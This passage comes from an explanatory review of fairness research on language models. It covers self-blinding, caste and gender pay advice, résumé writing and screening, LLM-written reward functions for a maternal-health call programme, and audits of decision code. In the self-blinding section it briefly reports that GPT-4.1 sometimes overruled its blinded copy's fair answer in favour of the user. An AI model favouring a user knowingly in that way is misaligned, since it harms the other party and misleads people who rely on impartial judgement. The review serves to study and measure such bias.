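3. The copy, which has seen nothing else, answers yes or no.
4. The original model reads that answer and gives its final decision.

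The copy can't respond to a label it never receives. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used the tool 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24%. When told not to discriminate, they almost never used it. The weak step is writing the redacted version. GPT-4.1's requests never named the person's race or gender in the conditions Christian and Mazor examined, but under the "ignore" instruction a third of them contained a gendered pronoun, as did 78% of Qwen's. Sometimes a model sent the case without the question.

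To study the last step separately, Christian and Mazor gave the models a correctly redacted request and an answer from the copy. Both models overwhelmingly adopted that answer. Their scores came closer to the blind decision than with any other method, and no significant bias for or against any group remained. The experiment shows that models will use a blind answer when they have one, but it doesn't show that they can be trusted to obtain one.

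A company that writes its own screening software could simply delete race and gender from each file before the model sees it. Self-blinding is more useful when nobody knows in advance what needs hiding. It also leaves a record if the model overrules its blinded copy's answer. In a related experiment on disputes between a user and another person, GPT-4.1 followed the blind answer 83% of the time when that answer favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the model was sometimes knowingly biased towards the user.

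### Pay advice in two languages

*RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) tested fairness instructions on more recent models. In its 39,150 prompts, imaginary technology workers and graduates in India asked what salary or pay rise to expect, what counter-offer to make, or what to charge for freelance work. Each prompt included one of 87 descriptions of the person's caste, religion, region, gender, disability or type of home town, except that some freelance prompts described the customer instead. Half the prompts were in English and half in Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians use online.

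For two prompts that differed only in this description, with answers Sₐ and S_b, the gap was:

gap = |Sₐ − S_b| / [(Sₐ + S_b) / 2] × 100%

If a model estimated 1 million rupees for one graduate and 1.2 million for another, the gap would be 18%. The average gap across nine models, five of which are shown in the table, was 20.2%. Consistency is measured with Kendall's W, which is 1 if a model always ranks the groups in the same order and close to 0 if the order is random.

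| Model | Gap in English | Gap in Hinglish | Consistency in English | Consistency in Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.3% | 7.9% | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.5% | 11.3% | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.9% | 19.0% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26.7% | 38.7% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Sarvam 105B | 39.8% | 36.0% | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The models with the largest gaps were the least consistent about whom they favoured. Rephrasing the question changed how DeepSeek and Sarvam, an Indian model, ranked the groups. Much of their 27% to 40% gaps therefore probably reflects unstable answers rather than a consistent preference for one caste over another. Repeating the test with an irrelevant detail in place of caste, such as a favourite colour, would show how much. Unstable advice is still a problem for the person who gets the low figure, but averaging several answers would help with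 instability and not with a stable bias.

Some patterns were stable. Across several models and tasks, models gave lower figures for people described as having an intellectual disability than for people described as having no disability. Models also often advised freelancers to charge customers from big cities more than customers from villages. Not everyone would call the second pattern a bias, since city customers may well be able to pay more.

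The gaps also varied by language. DeepSeek's were much larger in Hinglish than in English, while those of Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 14.3% in English to 9.3% in Hinglish. The models often ranked religions in a different order in the two languages, though their ranking of city and village was fairly steady. Auditing a model in English is therefore not enough to judge its advice in Hinglish.

Nair and colleagues tested an instruction to make the response fair and unbiased, but only on the salary question. The gaps shrank for seven of the nine models in English and eight in Hinglish. Sarvam's gap in English fell from 46.8% to 34.9%, the largest absolute improvement, but it remained the most biased model. DeepSeek's gap in English barely changed. The instruction widened the gaps in both languages for GLM 5.1, a Chinese model.

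Fairness instructions look more effective in Nair and colleagues' study than in Christian and Mazor's, but the two studies measured different things. Nair and colleagues compared groups with one another, not with the answer a model gives when the prompt leaves out the person's group. If the instruction led a model to give every graduate the same unrealistic salary, the gap between groups would fall to zero. Testing whether an instruction has improved the advice requires both comparisons, as well as a check that a graduate with better marks still gets a higher figure.

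### Résumés that models write and then screen

Removing names and labels protects an applicant only if the rest of the file doesn't reveal the same information. *Automating inequality?* (PNAS, November 2026) tested this with résumés written by language models. Elass (2024) had registered the plan in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. Under the plan, models would write and screen résumés for a woman, a man, or a person whose gender the prompt didn't state.

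In the main experiment of Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six models each generated 60 résumés for each of 98 occupations, for a total of 35,280. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, xAI's Grok 4.1, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek 3.2 and Mistral Large 3. The researchers assigned each applicant's gender at random. Models then scored the applicants and suggested salaries.

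Résumés that models wrote after being told the applicant's gender differed before any screening took place. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, reports that women's résumés more often stressed friendliness, helpfulness and a willingness to take on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a separate program could still identify the intended gender of 81% of the résumés, compared with about 50% for guessing if there were equal numbers of men and women. This doesn't prove that a screening model uses the same clues, and résumés people write themselves may reveal less or more.

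Averaged over all occupations, women and men received almost the same screening scores. But female applicants scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold fewer than 10% of jobs, and higher by about the same amount where women hold more than 80%. Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, says in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that a model can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation.

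A gap of 2.7% can affect who makes a shortlist, because many applicants may be close to the cut-off. In the researchers' hiring simulation, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screening. Women also got salary suggestions that were 1.6% lower on average when the prompt stated their gender, or about $79 less on a monthly salary of $5,000. Antipov gives a figure of about $186 for occupations with especially large pay gaps.

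To separate the effect of the gender label from that of the wording, the researchers changed only the label on a finished résumé. The score changed, so the models were responding to the label itself. The wording the models had chosen when writing the résumé also affected the scores. Hiding the label from the screening model would remove only part of the disadvantage, because the résumé would still reflect what the writing model had included or left out.

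Carrasco Farré notes that asking for neutrality had almost no effect, while an instruction to favour women raised their scores by more than 20%, over seven times the 2.7% penalty. Antipov reports that this increase occurred regardless of occupation, so it would have raised women's scores even where they already had an advantage. Giving the writing model details of the applicant's education and experience made the résumés less stereotyped, presumably because it had less to invent, but the scoring remained biased.

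The results also depended on how the prompt signalled gender. When the researchers used male and female names instead of labels, five of the six models still suggested lower pay for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 suggested higher pay for them. The experiments were in English, used the US labour market as their reference and didn't follow any real applicants.

Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found a similar pattern in Mexico. They created more than 14,000 CVs and switched only the name and stated gender. Women's CVs for truck-driving jobs scored higher when changed to a man's, and men's CVs for nursing or primary teaching scored higher when changed to a woman's. Because the pattern appears in more than one country, it is less likely to come from one set of prompts.

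### Which groups benefit

Other swap tests have found that models favor one group overall, but the favored group differs between tests. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* describes 27 gender comparisons across three models and nine occupations. Men's names were ahead in 51.9% of them, women's names were ahead in 11.1%, and the rest were even. In the racial comparisons, White-associated names were ahead of Black-associated names 85.1% of the time and behind 8.6% of the time. These percentages show how often one group was ahead, but not by how much.

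By contrast, the 29-model hiring study by Wang and colleagues found advantages for women and Black candidates among models with further training. *Fragile preferences* reports that models have tended to favour women in experiments where they choose between two candidates. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) also studied such pairs. In the clinical experiment on social status, women had higher odds of selection in all seven scenarios.

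The type of model probably explains some of the conflict. The Brookings tests examined retrieval, in which a system picks the documents whose text best matches a query, such as a job description. Retrieval relies heavily on associations between words. A chatbot has also gone through further training, which seems to push its choices about women and Black candidates the other way. The mix of occupations may explain some of the conflict too, since the same model could show a bias against women in a test with many engineering jobs and a bias against men in one with many nursing jobs. A claim that "AI favours women" or "AI favours men" therefore needs to specify the model, the occupations, the cue and the format of the choice.

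### Whether a tilt can be fair

Suppose a model gives women a small advantage over otherwise identical men. One view is that this is discrimination, whichever group gains. On this view, the man who loses the job did nothing to deserve it, and a history of unfairness to women doesn't show that the woman who got the job suffered from it. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, takes a similar position in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*. It treats the influence of gender and ethnicity on models' choices as a source of unfair treatment and recommends masking demographic information. But it considers masking insufficient and thinks it essential to keep monitoring results by group.

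The opposing view is that treating two files equally does not treat two people equally if the files are already skewed. In the résumé experiment, for example, a writing model described women in less favorable terms than comparable men, and a screening model blind to gender would pass that disadvantage on. Raising the women's scores by the amount the wording lowered them would bring the decision closer to the one they would have received with fairly written résumés.

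The two views conflict most when the cause of a disadvantage isn't in the applicant's file, for instance when a woman has less experience because earlier employers turned her away. A swap test only shows how the model behaves, which both sides can agree on, so it can't settle whether to correct for that disadvantage.

They could also agree that the tilts found so far are poor corrections. A fair correction would be about as large as a known disadvantage and go to the people who suffered it. The instruction to favour women added more than 20% to their scores in every kind of occupation. Models' unprompted tilts don't follow any clear principle of compensation either. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, Black and female candidates gained, while disabled candidates, who also face discrimination at work, lost. An employer who believes in group-level correction would do better to decide its size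 openly for each occupation and apply it outside the model, where applicants and courts can examine it.

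## Simulations in which a model designs an allocation policy

In the system that Behari and colleagues built around the Indian charity ARMMAN, a health worker can type "slightly favour older mothers" without saying by how much. A language model supplies the number, and a planning program applies it to everyone enrolled. How much difference the number makes depends on how that program chooses whom to call.

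### Restless bandits

The program solves a restless bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler deciding which slot machines, or one-armed bandits, to play. Here each mother corresponds to a machine. She is engaged in a given week if she listened to more than 30 seconds of the recorded message, and not engaged otherwise. Health workers can phone only a limited number of mothers, and a call changes a mother's chance of being engaged afterwards. The problem is "restless" because mothers start and stop listening whether or not anyone calls them.

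A planner that looked only one week ahead could rank the mothers with a simple index:

index = w × (p₁ − p₀)

Here w is the reward for having this mother engaged, p₁ is her chance of being engaged next week if someone calls her, and p₀ is her chance if nobody does. Suppose a call would raise one mother's chance from 30% to 50% and another's from 80% to 85%. If w is 1 for both, their indexes are 0.20 and 0.05, so the first mother gets the call. Real planners also count rewards in later weeks. The Whittle index, a standard method for doing this, is the extra reward that would make not calling a mother worth as much as calling her.

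ARMMAN already uses planners of this kind, with the same weight w for every mother, and earlier field studies found that they cut drops in engagement by about 30%. With equal weights, calls go to the mothers whose behaviour they change most. If richer mothers respond better to calls, they will get more calls, even if the reward function doesn't include income. A reward function can counteract this by giving some mothers a larger w.

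### From a sentence to a call list

Behari and colleagues call their system the Decision-Language Model. It works in a loop:

1. A health worker types a command. The system passes it to the language model, Google's Gemini Pro, with a list of the columns in the mothers' records and instructions for writing a one-line formula.
2. The model writes two candidate reward functions.
3. For each candidate, a planner learns in simulation which mothers to call.
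4. A program reports what share of all engagement came from each age range, education level, income bracket and so on.
5. The model reads these shares and picks the candidate that best fits the command. The system adds that candidate to the prompt, and the model tries again.

The researchers call the last two steps reflection. In one run, the model was told to focus slightly on the oldest mothers. Women aged 51 to 60 accounted for 28.2% of engagement under one candidate and 31.7% under the other, and the model chose the second. The model was never shown the researchers' own formula. A health worker could read the same report and overrule the choice.

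The researchers wrote 16 commands and ran each one 200 times, drawing 48 mothers per run from the 7,668 in the data. They scored each policy against a planner that used their own reference formula:

score = (R − R_random) / (R_reference − R_random)

Each policy's score is its total reward under the reference formula, scaled so that random calls score 0 and the reference planner scores 1. The Decision-Language Model averaged 0.93 with reflection and 0.87 without it. The default policy, which weights all mothers equally, averaged 0.57.

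### Right outcomes from the wrong columns

Behari and colleagues also checked whether the model's formulas used the right columns. Precision is the share of a formula's columns that also appear in the reference formula. In their results, precision was below 0.5 for eight of the 16 commands without reflection and for six with it, although they describe it as consistently high.

| Whom the command favours | Precision with reflection | Score without reflection | Score with reflection |
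|---|---|---|---|
| Women who take evening calls and registered through an NGO | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Hindi speakers | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Women with little education | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| The bottom 12.5% by income | 0.29 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Women who don't own their phone | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Women who are hard to reach for technical reasons | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

The model did well when a command nearly named a column in the data, as with Hindi speakers, but worse when someone had to decide who belonged to a group.

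Some of these low figures may understate the model's performance, because precision measures agreement with one team's reading of each command, and not all of those readings are good. The reference formula for little education rewards only illiterate women. A formula that also rewarded women who left school by fifth grade would get a precision of 0.5, though many people would call it the better reading. Another command favours women who probably work early in the morning and late at night. Its reference formula rewards women who asked for calls at 8:30–10:30 a.m. or 12:30–3:30 p.m. and includes no evening slot, which looks like a mistake.

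That doesn't explain the command about phone ownership, since the records have columns for it. The model mostly missed them and still scored 0.97. Behari and colleagues suggest that it may find proxies, which are other columns that correlate with the right ones. A policy that uses education to find women without phones, for example, could look fine in the totals but miss an educated woman who has to borrow her husband's phone. The score may also not be very sensitive to the choice of columns.

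### How slight is "slightly"?

All 16 commands ask the planner to keep prioritizing everyone and to give some group a slight preference. The reference formulas have the form

reward = 0.1s + 2s × g

where s is 1 if the mother is engaged and g is 1 if she belongs to the favoured group. An engaged mother in the group is therefore worth 2.1, and any other engaged mother is worth 0.1. That is a ratio of 21 to 1.

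With the one-week index, a call that raises a favoured mother's chance of listening by 5 percentage points is worth 2.1 × 0.05 = 0.105. A call that raises any other mother's chance from 0 to 100% is worth only 0.1. The favoured mother would therefore get the call even though it barely affects her, which few health workers would call a slight preference.

One of the model's formulas for the oldest mothers was s + 0.2s × g, a ratio of 1.2 to 1. This seems much closer to the command, but the researchers scored it, like all the others, against the 21-to-1 reference. A sample prompt in the paper includes a worked example, about mothers who are old and rich, with the same weights as the reference, 0.1 and 2. A model could match the reference by copying those weights, without interpreting the word "slightly". The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether the model can judge the size of a preference,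 which matters as much to the mothers as the choice of group.

### Illiteracy as a technical problem

The clearest case of an assumption entering a policy is the command to infer which women have technical problems reaching a phone. As described earlier, the researchers' formula favoured women whose phone belongs to a husband or another relative, and one of Gemini's formulas brought in illiteracy. In full, that formula was:

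reward = 0.1s + 1.5s × (illiterate or husband's phone or evening call)

Because of the "or", any one of the three conditions is enough. An illiterate woman with her own phone gets a weight of 1.6, the same as a woman who depends on her husband's phone. A woman who shares her mother-in-law's phone gets a weight of 0.1 unless she is also illiterate or takes evening calls. The assumption moves calls away from some of the women the command was meant to help. An audit for discrimination against illiterate women wouldn't catch this, because the error favours them.

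This formula came from the version without reflection. With reflection, the model dropped illiteracy from the formula and rewarded women who used a husband's phone and had enrolled through an NGO, ARMMAN or a health centre. If those are the only ways to enrol, the enrolment condition has no effect. The new formula still left out phones that belong to other relatives.

Behari and colleagues accept that reflection may not help with ambiguous commands and that a person may have to step in. This is because the model compares the outcomes with its own reading of the command during reflection. If it takes illiteracy to be a technical problem, it will count a report that many illiterate women are now engaged as a success. Asking the health worker whether illiteracy should count would resolve the ambiguity, but the loop has no step for that.

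### Taking the final choice away from the model

Commands that favour two groups, such as older mothers and low-income mothers, create another difficulty because calls to one group leave fewer for the other. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, found that the Decision-Language Model handled such commands erratically. It sometimes picked a formula that strongly favoured one group, and sometimes picked one that was worse for both groups than another candidate it had already written.

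Their alternative, the Social Choice Language Model, separates writing the formulas from choosing among them. A language model writes 20 candidates over five rounds. A scorer rates each candidate separately on every clause of the command, such as "prioritize older mothers" and "prioritize low-income mothers". Finally, a fixed rule that the user has selected from three options combines the clause scores and picks the winner. The utilitarian rule picks the candidate with the highest sum, the Nash rule picks the one with the highest product, and the egalitarian rule picks the one whose lowest score is highest.

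| Candidate | Score for older mothers | Score for low-income mothers | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.4 | 1.05 | 0.26 | 0.4 |

If A and B are the only candidates, the utilitarian rule picks A, and the other two pick B. With C added, the Nash rule switches to C, so each rule picks a different policy. All three belong to one family, the generalized mean of the scores s₁ to sₗ:

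f_p = [(s₁^p + … + sₗ^p) / l]^(1/p)

Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which ranks candidates in the same order as the product. As p approaches minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score.

The advantage of this design is that a health worker can see the rule and object to it. But the rule is fair between clauses, not necessarily between people. If 50 mothers are old and 1,000 are poor, the clauses for age and poverty still count equally unless the user gives them different weights.

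### When the scores are wrong

The scorer can make mistakes, so Verma and colleagues worked out how much damage these can do. Suppose every estimated score s̃ is within a factor α of the true score s, where α is at most 1:

α × s ≤ s̃ ≤ s / α

Let R* be the candidate that is truly best and R̃ the one that looks best to the selector. Then:

f(s(R̃)) ≥ α × f(s̃(R̃)) ≥ α × f(s̃(R*)) ≥ α² × f(s(R*))

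The first and last steps hold because f rises with the scores and scales with them. The middle step holds because the selector chose R̃, so R̃'s estimated value is at least as high as R*'s. Choosing the wrong candidate therefore loses at most a fraction 1 − α² of the best candidate's value.

If the scores are within a factor of 0.9 of the true values, the loss can't exceed 19%. For example, suppose candidates A and B have true averages of 0.55 and 0.50 under the utilitarian rule. Errors of that size could lower A's score to 0.495 and raise B's to 0.556. The selector would then choose B and lose about 9%, which is within the bound.

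The guarantee only compares the chosen formula with the best of the 20 candidates, and all 20 could be poor. The proof also requires positive scores, but the simulator's scores are percentage changes from the default policy, which are negative whenever a group does worse than under that policy.

A more basic problem is that the clause scores also depend on the language model. The simulator scores each clause with a reward function that the Decision-Language Model wrote for that clause alone. If the model treats illiterate women as technically hard to reach, policies that favour them will score highly. Moving the final choice out of the language model makes the trade-off between groups explicit, but the model's reward functions still determine who is in each group.

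### Results for two groups at once

Verma and colleagues tested 12 two-group commands on ARMMAN data, with 2,100 mothers and 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. They measured how much each favoured group's engagement changed relative to the default policy. The table shows the sum of the two groups' changes and the change for the group that did worse.

| Method | Sum of both changes | Change for the group that did worse |
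|---|---|---|
| Language model, one attempt | −0.9% | −7.3% |
| Decision-Language Model | 6.2% | −5.3% |
| External selector, simulated scores, utilitarian | 21.5% | 2.2% |
| External selector, simulated scores, egalitarian | 11.5% | 2.1% |
| External selector, scores from a language model, utilitarian | 8.7% | −6.5% |
| External selector, scores from a language model, egalitarian | 8.2% | −1.6% |

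With the Decision-Language Model, one of the two groups the command was meant to help usually ended up worse off than with no command. The external selector with simulated scores avoided this on average. The source of the scores made a large difference. When a language model rated the candidates from 1 to 5 instead, the less fortunate group fared slightly worse under the utilitarian selector than under the Decision-Language Model.

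The egalitarian rule, which is meant to protect whichever group does worse, here protected that group no better than the utilitarian rule did and lost about half of the total gain. It had an advantage when the researchers defined the groups more broadly.

The table counts only the most extreme bracket as "low" or "high", so low-income mothers are those in the lowest income bracket. When the researchers counted the three most extreme brackets instead, the sum fell from 21.5% to −3.4% for the utilitarian selector and from 6.2% to −8.7% for the Decision-Language Model. Verma and colleagues emphasize that the ranking of the methods stayed much the same. But a charity that counts the lowest three brackets as low-income would conclude that its command had backfired.

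### Side effects on groups nobody mentioned

When a policy favours one group, calls also shift between groups that the command didn't mention. In an example from Verma and colleagues, a command to prioritize low-income mothers reduced the benefit to highly educated mothers, because income and education are correlated. The health worker might not mind this side effect, but she would probably want to know about it.

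The researchers measured such shifts with the earth mover's distance, which is the amount of benefit that moves multiplied by how far it moves. If 10% of all benefit moves from graduates to women two education levels lower, and each level counts as one step, the shift is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. They then compared two ways of preventing these shifts. One was to ask the language model, in words, to keep them small. The other was to give the external selector another clause to score, such as "don't shift the benefit by education". The averages cover 18 commands, six with one favoured group and 12 with two.

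| Who chooses the formula, and on what basis | Change for favoured groups | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, priorities only | 6.8% | 0.302 |
| Language model, also asked to avoid side effects | −0.25% | 0.276 |
| External selector, priorities only | 13.1% | 0.316 |
| External selector, also scored on side effects | 15.4% | 0.099 |

Asking in words barely changed the side effects and eliminated the benefit to the favoured groups. The external selector cut the shift by more than two thirds without reducing that benefit, which rose slightly from 13.1% to 15.4%, possibly by chance. On entirely artificial data, the request in words again failed, while the selector reduced the shift from 1.218 to 0.239. These results fit Cookson and colleagues' earlier finding that stating a formula works better than using the word "fair".

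However, the comparison favours the selector, which scored candidates on the same distance that the researchers later used to judge the results. The language model had to estimate the shifts from long lists of totals for each group. A model that received the distance as a number, or could run code to compute it, might do much better, but the experiment didn't test this.

Some shifts are also arguably not harms. If poor mothers tend to have little schooling, a policy that helps them will almost inevitably move benefit towards the less educated, and someone who wants to help the poor may welcome that. The distance treats this movement as damage to be minimized. It also misses shifts between groups that the data don't distinguish. This experiment used only age, income and education, so a policy could have moved calls from Marathi speakers to Hindi speakers without affecting the score, even though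 Behari and colleagues had described language as a sign of ethnicity.

### Simulated mothers

Both teams tested their systems only in simulation, so neither system has affected which mothers receive calls. The tests used English commands and Gemini Pro, an early model that Google has since replaced with far more capable ones. A current model would probably pick the right columns more often, but it still couldn't determine how many income brackets a particular health worker has in mind.

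The simulations are weakest on how much a call helps, which is what matters most to the planner. During the seven weeks in which ARMMAN collected the data, only 20% of the mothers received a live call or similar contact, so the records contain little evidence about the effect of calls. Verma and colleagues considered the resulting estimates too noisy and made up the effects instead. They let the effect of a call depend on age, income and education, and in two of their three datasets a single feature mattered far more than the others. Their percentages are therefore reasonable for comparing methods of choosing a formula, but not for predicting how many more low-income mothers would listen.

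The stakes in this setting are also limited, because all the mothers still get the recorded messages and any of them can request a live call. Allocating hospital beds in the same way would require much stronger evidence.

### Later work on the same problem

*PRIORITY2REWARD* (Verma, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool in which health workers type a preference and see how the resulting policy changes outcomes for each demographic group. It shows outcomes because health workers can check who benefits more easily than they can check a formula. This tool, too, has been run only on a simulated programme.

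An example in *Balancing Act* suggests why such a display is useful. The command is to focus on young mothers, but the model's formula rewards column 7, which in that prompt's list marks women who finished grades six to nine. In the longer list that Behari and colleagues used, column 7 was the youngest age group, so this may be a slip in preparing the example and not the model's error. Either way, the formula looks sensible until someone compares it with the list, whereas a chart of outcomes by age would immediately show that something was wrong.

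Another approach keeps the charity's original goal and lets the language model add to it. In *VORTEX*, Xiong and Tambe (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a bonus for certain groups, which a program added to the existing reward. After each round, the model received the changes in total engagement and in the favoured group's share of calls, then adjusted the bonus. They simulated 800 mothers, half with low incomes and half with high, and 400 calls per round.

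With no preference specified, the planner gave 78% of the calls to high-income mothers and 22% to low-income mothers. Since the two groups were the same size, demographic parity would have required 50% each. When the command favoured low-income mothers, their share rose to 75%. This roughly reverses the bias, although Xiong and Tambe describe it as a correction and the preferences in their experiment were supposed to be slight.

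Every preference they tested lowered total engagement, as expected when a planner already maximizes it. Their system kept engagement steadier over five rounds than the Decision-Language Model, whose results varied widely. They also prove that the process converges on a policy that no other policy beats on both engagement and the stated preference. The proof assumes that the written feedback points in the right direction on average, apart from a limited bias. It doesn't show whether a language model's feedback meets this assumption, which is the main thing a reader would need to know.

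A longer version of the paper, *VORTEX* (2025), includes a sample of this feedback, which recommends a larger reward for patients under 25 and a smaller one for patients over 60, on the grounds that the older patients "yield no benefit". Even if that is true on average in the simulation, the change would apply to every patient over 60, including those a call would help. In real use, it could also become hard to correct because, as in the hiring game with invented groups, a planner that stopped calling older patients would no longer collect the results that might prove it wrong.

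Both approaches rely on large commercial models, which some charities can't use because their data are too sensitive. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, therefore trained a model to write reward functions directly. For the training data, another language model judged which of two reward functions better fits a command such as "prioritize older individuals." These judgments are unreliable because such commands are ambiguous and because nobody can tell how good a reward function is without working out the policy it leads to.

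Their method makes the model less confident when the judge is unsure. If q is the judge's probability that the first formula is better, the training treats the true probability as lying anywhere within

q ± √(ρ × q × (1 − q))

and prepares for whichever value in that range is worst for the model. The user sets ρ. With ρ = 0.04, a toss-up of q = 0.5 becomes a range from 0.40 to 0.60, while a clear judgment of q = 0.95 becomes a range from about 0.91 to 0.99. In simulation, the trained model performed about as well as the Decision-Language Model and cost much less to run, because it needed no repeated rounds of simulation. The method protects against hesitant judgments. It gives little protection against a judge that is confident and wrong, for example one that always takes "impoverished" to mean "illiterate".

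### Equity as one score among five

*Intelli-Planner* (Yong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, by now a very old model, to help redesign neighbourhoods in Beijing, Chicago and Madrid. The language model set targets for each type of land use and recommended uses for each plot. A separate program learned which combination scored best. The score was the sum of five parts, each worth at most 1: services, ecology, economy, equity and the satisfaction of the people affected.

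The system had the highest total score in all three cities but never the highest equity score. In Madrid it scored 0.59 on equity, while a method that relied on a language model's recommendations alone scored 0.81. Because the total is a plain sum, a plan can lose points on equity and make them up with offices and parks, just as candidate A makes up for its low score on one group with a high score on the other.

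The equity score itself is also a peculiar measure. For schools and for hospitals, it takes the distance from each residential area to the nearest one and compares the longest distance with the shortest:

equity = e^(−(longest − shortest) / 800)

with distances in metres, averaged over schools and hospitals. A difference of 400 metres gives 0.61. Yong and colleagues intended the measure to protect children and elderly people, but the formula doesn't include where either group lives. If every home were exactly 3 kilometres from a hospital, the hospital part of the score would be perfect.

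The satisfaction score came from the language model, which played residents, developers and the government and rated the plans in each role. The researchers call the process participatory, but no real residents, developers or officials took part. If the model's portrayals include stereotypes about who cares about what, plans that fit those stereotypes will score higher.

### Advice for people whom a policy judges

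Many people now ask a language model how to respond to allocation policies. If the advice helps some groups more than others, a fair policy can produce unequal results. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) tested this for hiring, loans, law school, personal income and public assistance. In each setting, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, without seeing the scoring rule, advised 1,000 simulated people on where to put their effort, such as education or computer skills. The study compared the results with a standard theory in which everyone knows the rule and weighs a higher score against the effort it takes.

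Unfairness was measured as the difference between groups in how much people's scores, or their true qualifications, improved. There was no evidence that the models' advice made outcomes less fair than the theory predicts. In law school admissions, for example, the gap between the sexes in score gains was at most 0.002 with any of the models, while the theory predicts 0.003.

The hiring results look less reassuring. The theoretical gap in score gains between age groups was 0.015. GPT-4.1's advice produced a gap of 0.016, GPT-5's 0.051 and GPT-4o's 0.078. GPT-4o's advice raised scores by 0.212 on average, so its gap was more than a third of the average gain. Xie and colleagues support their overall conclusion by noting that in each of 15 comparisons, at least one of the three models came within 0.03 of the theoretical value. This test is lenient because an applicant normally asks only one model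 and can't pick the fairest of three afterwards.

The simulation also compared only age groups in four settings and only sexes in the fifth, so the results don't cover race or disability. It also had everyone follow the advice. If 80% of younger applicants but only 40% of older ones used a model that raised each user's score by 0.212, the younger group would gain about 0.085 more on average, even if the advice were equally good for both.

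## Audits of decision code written by language models

A mistake in decision code affects everyone the program evaluates, not just one applicant. The reward functions for the maternal health charity were one-line examples of such code. Researchers have also audited thousands of longer programs that models wrote to score borrowers, defendants and job candidates.

A program can use a protected attribute in an explicit rule, such as `if race == "Black": score -= 1`. Anyone who reads that line can see whom it harms and by how much. A program can also include race among the inputs to a prediction model, as in `features = ["income", "savings", "race"]`. The model learns from past records, so if lenders used to refuse Black applicants more often, it may learn to do the same. Reading the code won't reveal whom that line favours or by how much, because that depends on the data.

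### Explicit rules and lists of inputs

Early audits looked only at explicit rules. *Uncovering and Quantifying Social Biases in Code Generation* (2023) gave models unfinished functions with names like "find_disgusting_people" and checked which groups the completed code picked out. In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026) object that such loaded prompts don't resemble what programmers ask for at work.

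Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026), in *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, compared explicit rules with prediction pipelines, which are programs that load records, choose columns and train a model on them. They used seven datasets on subjects such as credit, reoffending, income and passing the bar exam. For each dataset, they prepared 50 versions of a prompt that listed the available columns and let the language model choose among them. They also added three irrelevant columns, for an ID number, a favourite colour and a favourite prime number. Nine open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini each wrote both kinds of program.

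One of the ten models, Google's Gemma 3 27B, also read every program, including its own, and listed the columns that influenced the decision. It was right 98% of the time on 126 programs that one of the researchers had labelled by hand.

On average, a protected attribute appeared in 87.7% of the pipelines and 59.2% of the explicit rules. The difference was sometimes much larger. For income prediction, Qwen2.5 Coder 32B included race in 94% of its pipelines but showed no statistically significant use of race in its explicit rules, so an audit of the rules alone would have missed the bias in its pipelines.

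The models were selective about which columns they used. Llama 3.3 70B kept 89.1% of the protected attributes but only 11.0% of the irrelevant ones. Bui and colleagues call this a deliberate choice, but the prompt had told the models to use only useful attributes. Race and age often help to predict the outcomes in these records, unlike favourite colour. A model that selected columns purely by how well they predict the outcome would produce the same result without preferring any group. The law still restricts using protected attributes this way in several of these fields.

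The audit also counts some debatable cases. For some tasks, it treats city and region as protected attributes. The crime dataset describes communities rather than individuals, so no person gains or loses directly from a prediction.

### Why pipelines include more protected attributes

Llama's use of protected attributes in explicit rules fell from 90% to 20% when Bui and colleagues raised the number of other columns in the crime data from 5 to 90, but its use of them in pipelines only fell from 95% to 93%.

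This probably has a lot to do with effort. Each explicit rule needs its own condition and point value, so a model writing rules uses only a few columns, whereas adding a column to a list takes one word. If so, part of the gap between 59% and 88% reflects how many columns each kind of program uses rather than how carefully the model handles race.

Program length matters less. In one test, the researchers told the models not to use protected attributes and asked only for the part of the pipeline that loads the data. These short programs still included protected attributes about 63% of the time, compared with 47% for explicit rules written under the same instruction.

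### Recognising a protected attribute and leaving it out

Bui and colleagues tested two fairness instructions, each with and without a request to think step by step. The general instruction asked for code without bias, and the specific one prohibited the use of protected attributes. The table shows how often programs used a protected attribute. The rows with instructions are averages over the nine open models.

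| Fairness instruction | Explicit rules | Pipelines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 88% |
| General | 58% | 90% |
| General, step by step | 48% | 82% |
| Specific | 47% | 66% |
| Specific, step by step | 41% | 58% |

The general instruction had almost no effect, and the most effective one still left protected attributes in more than half of the pipelines. In one answer under that instruction, Llama kept race and the number of foreigners but left out favourite colour and favourite prime number, which it said probably weren't relevant.

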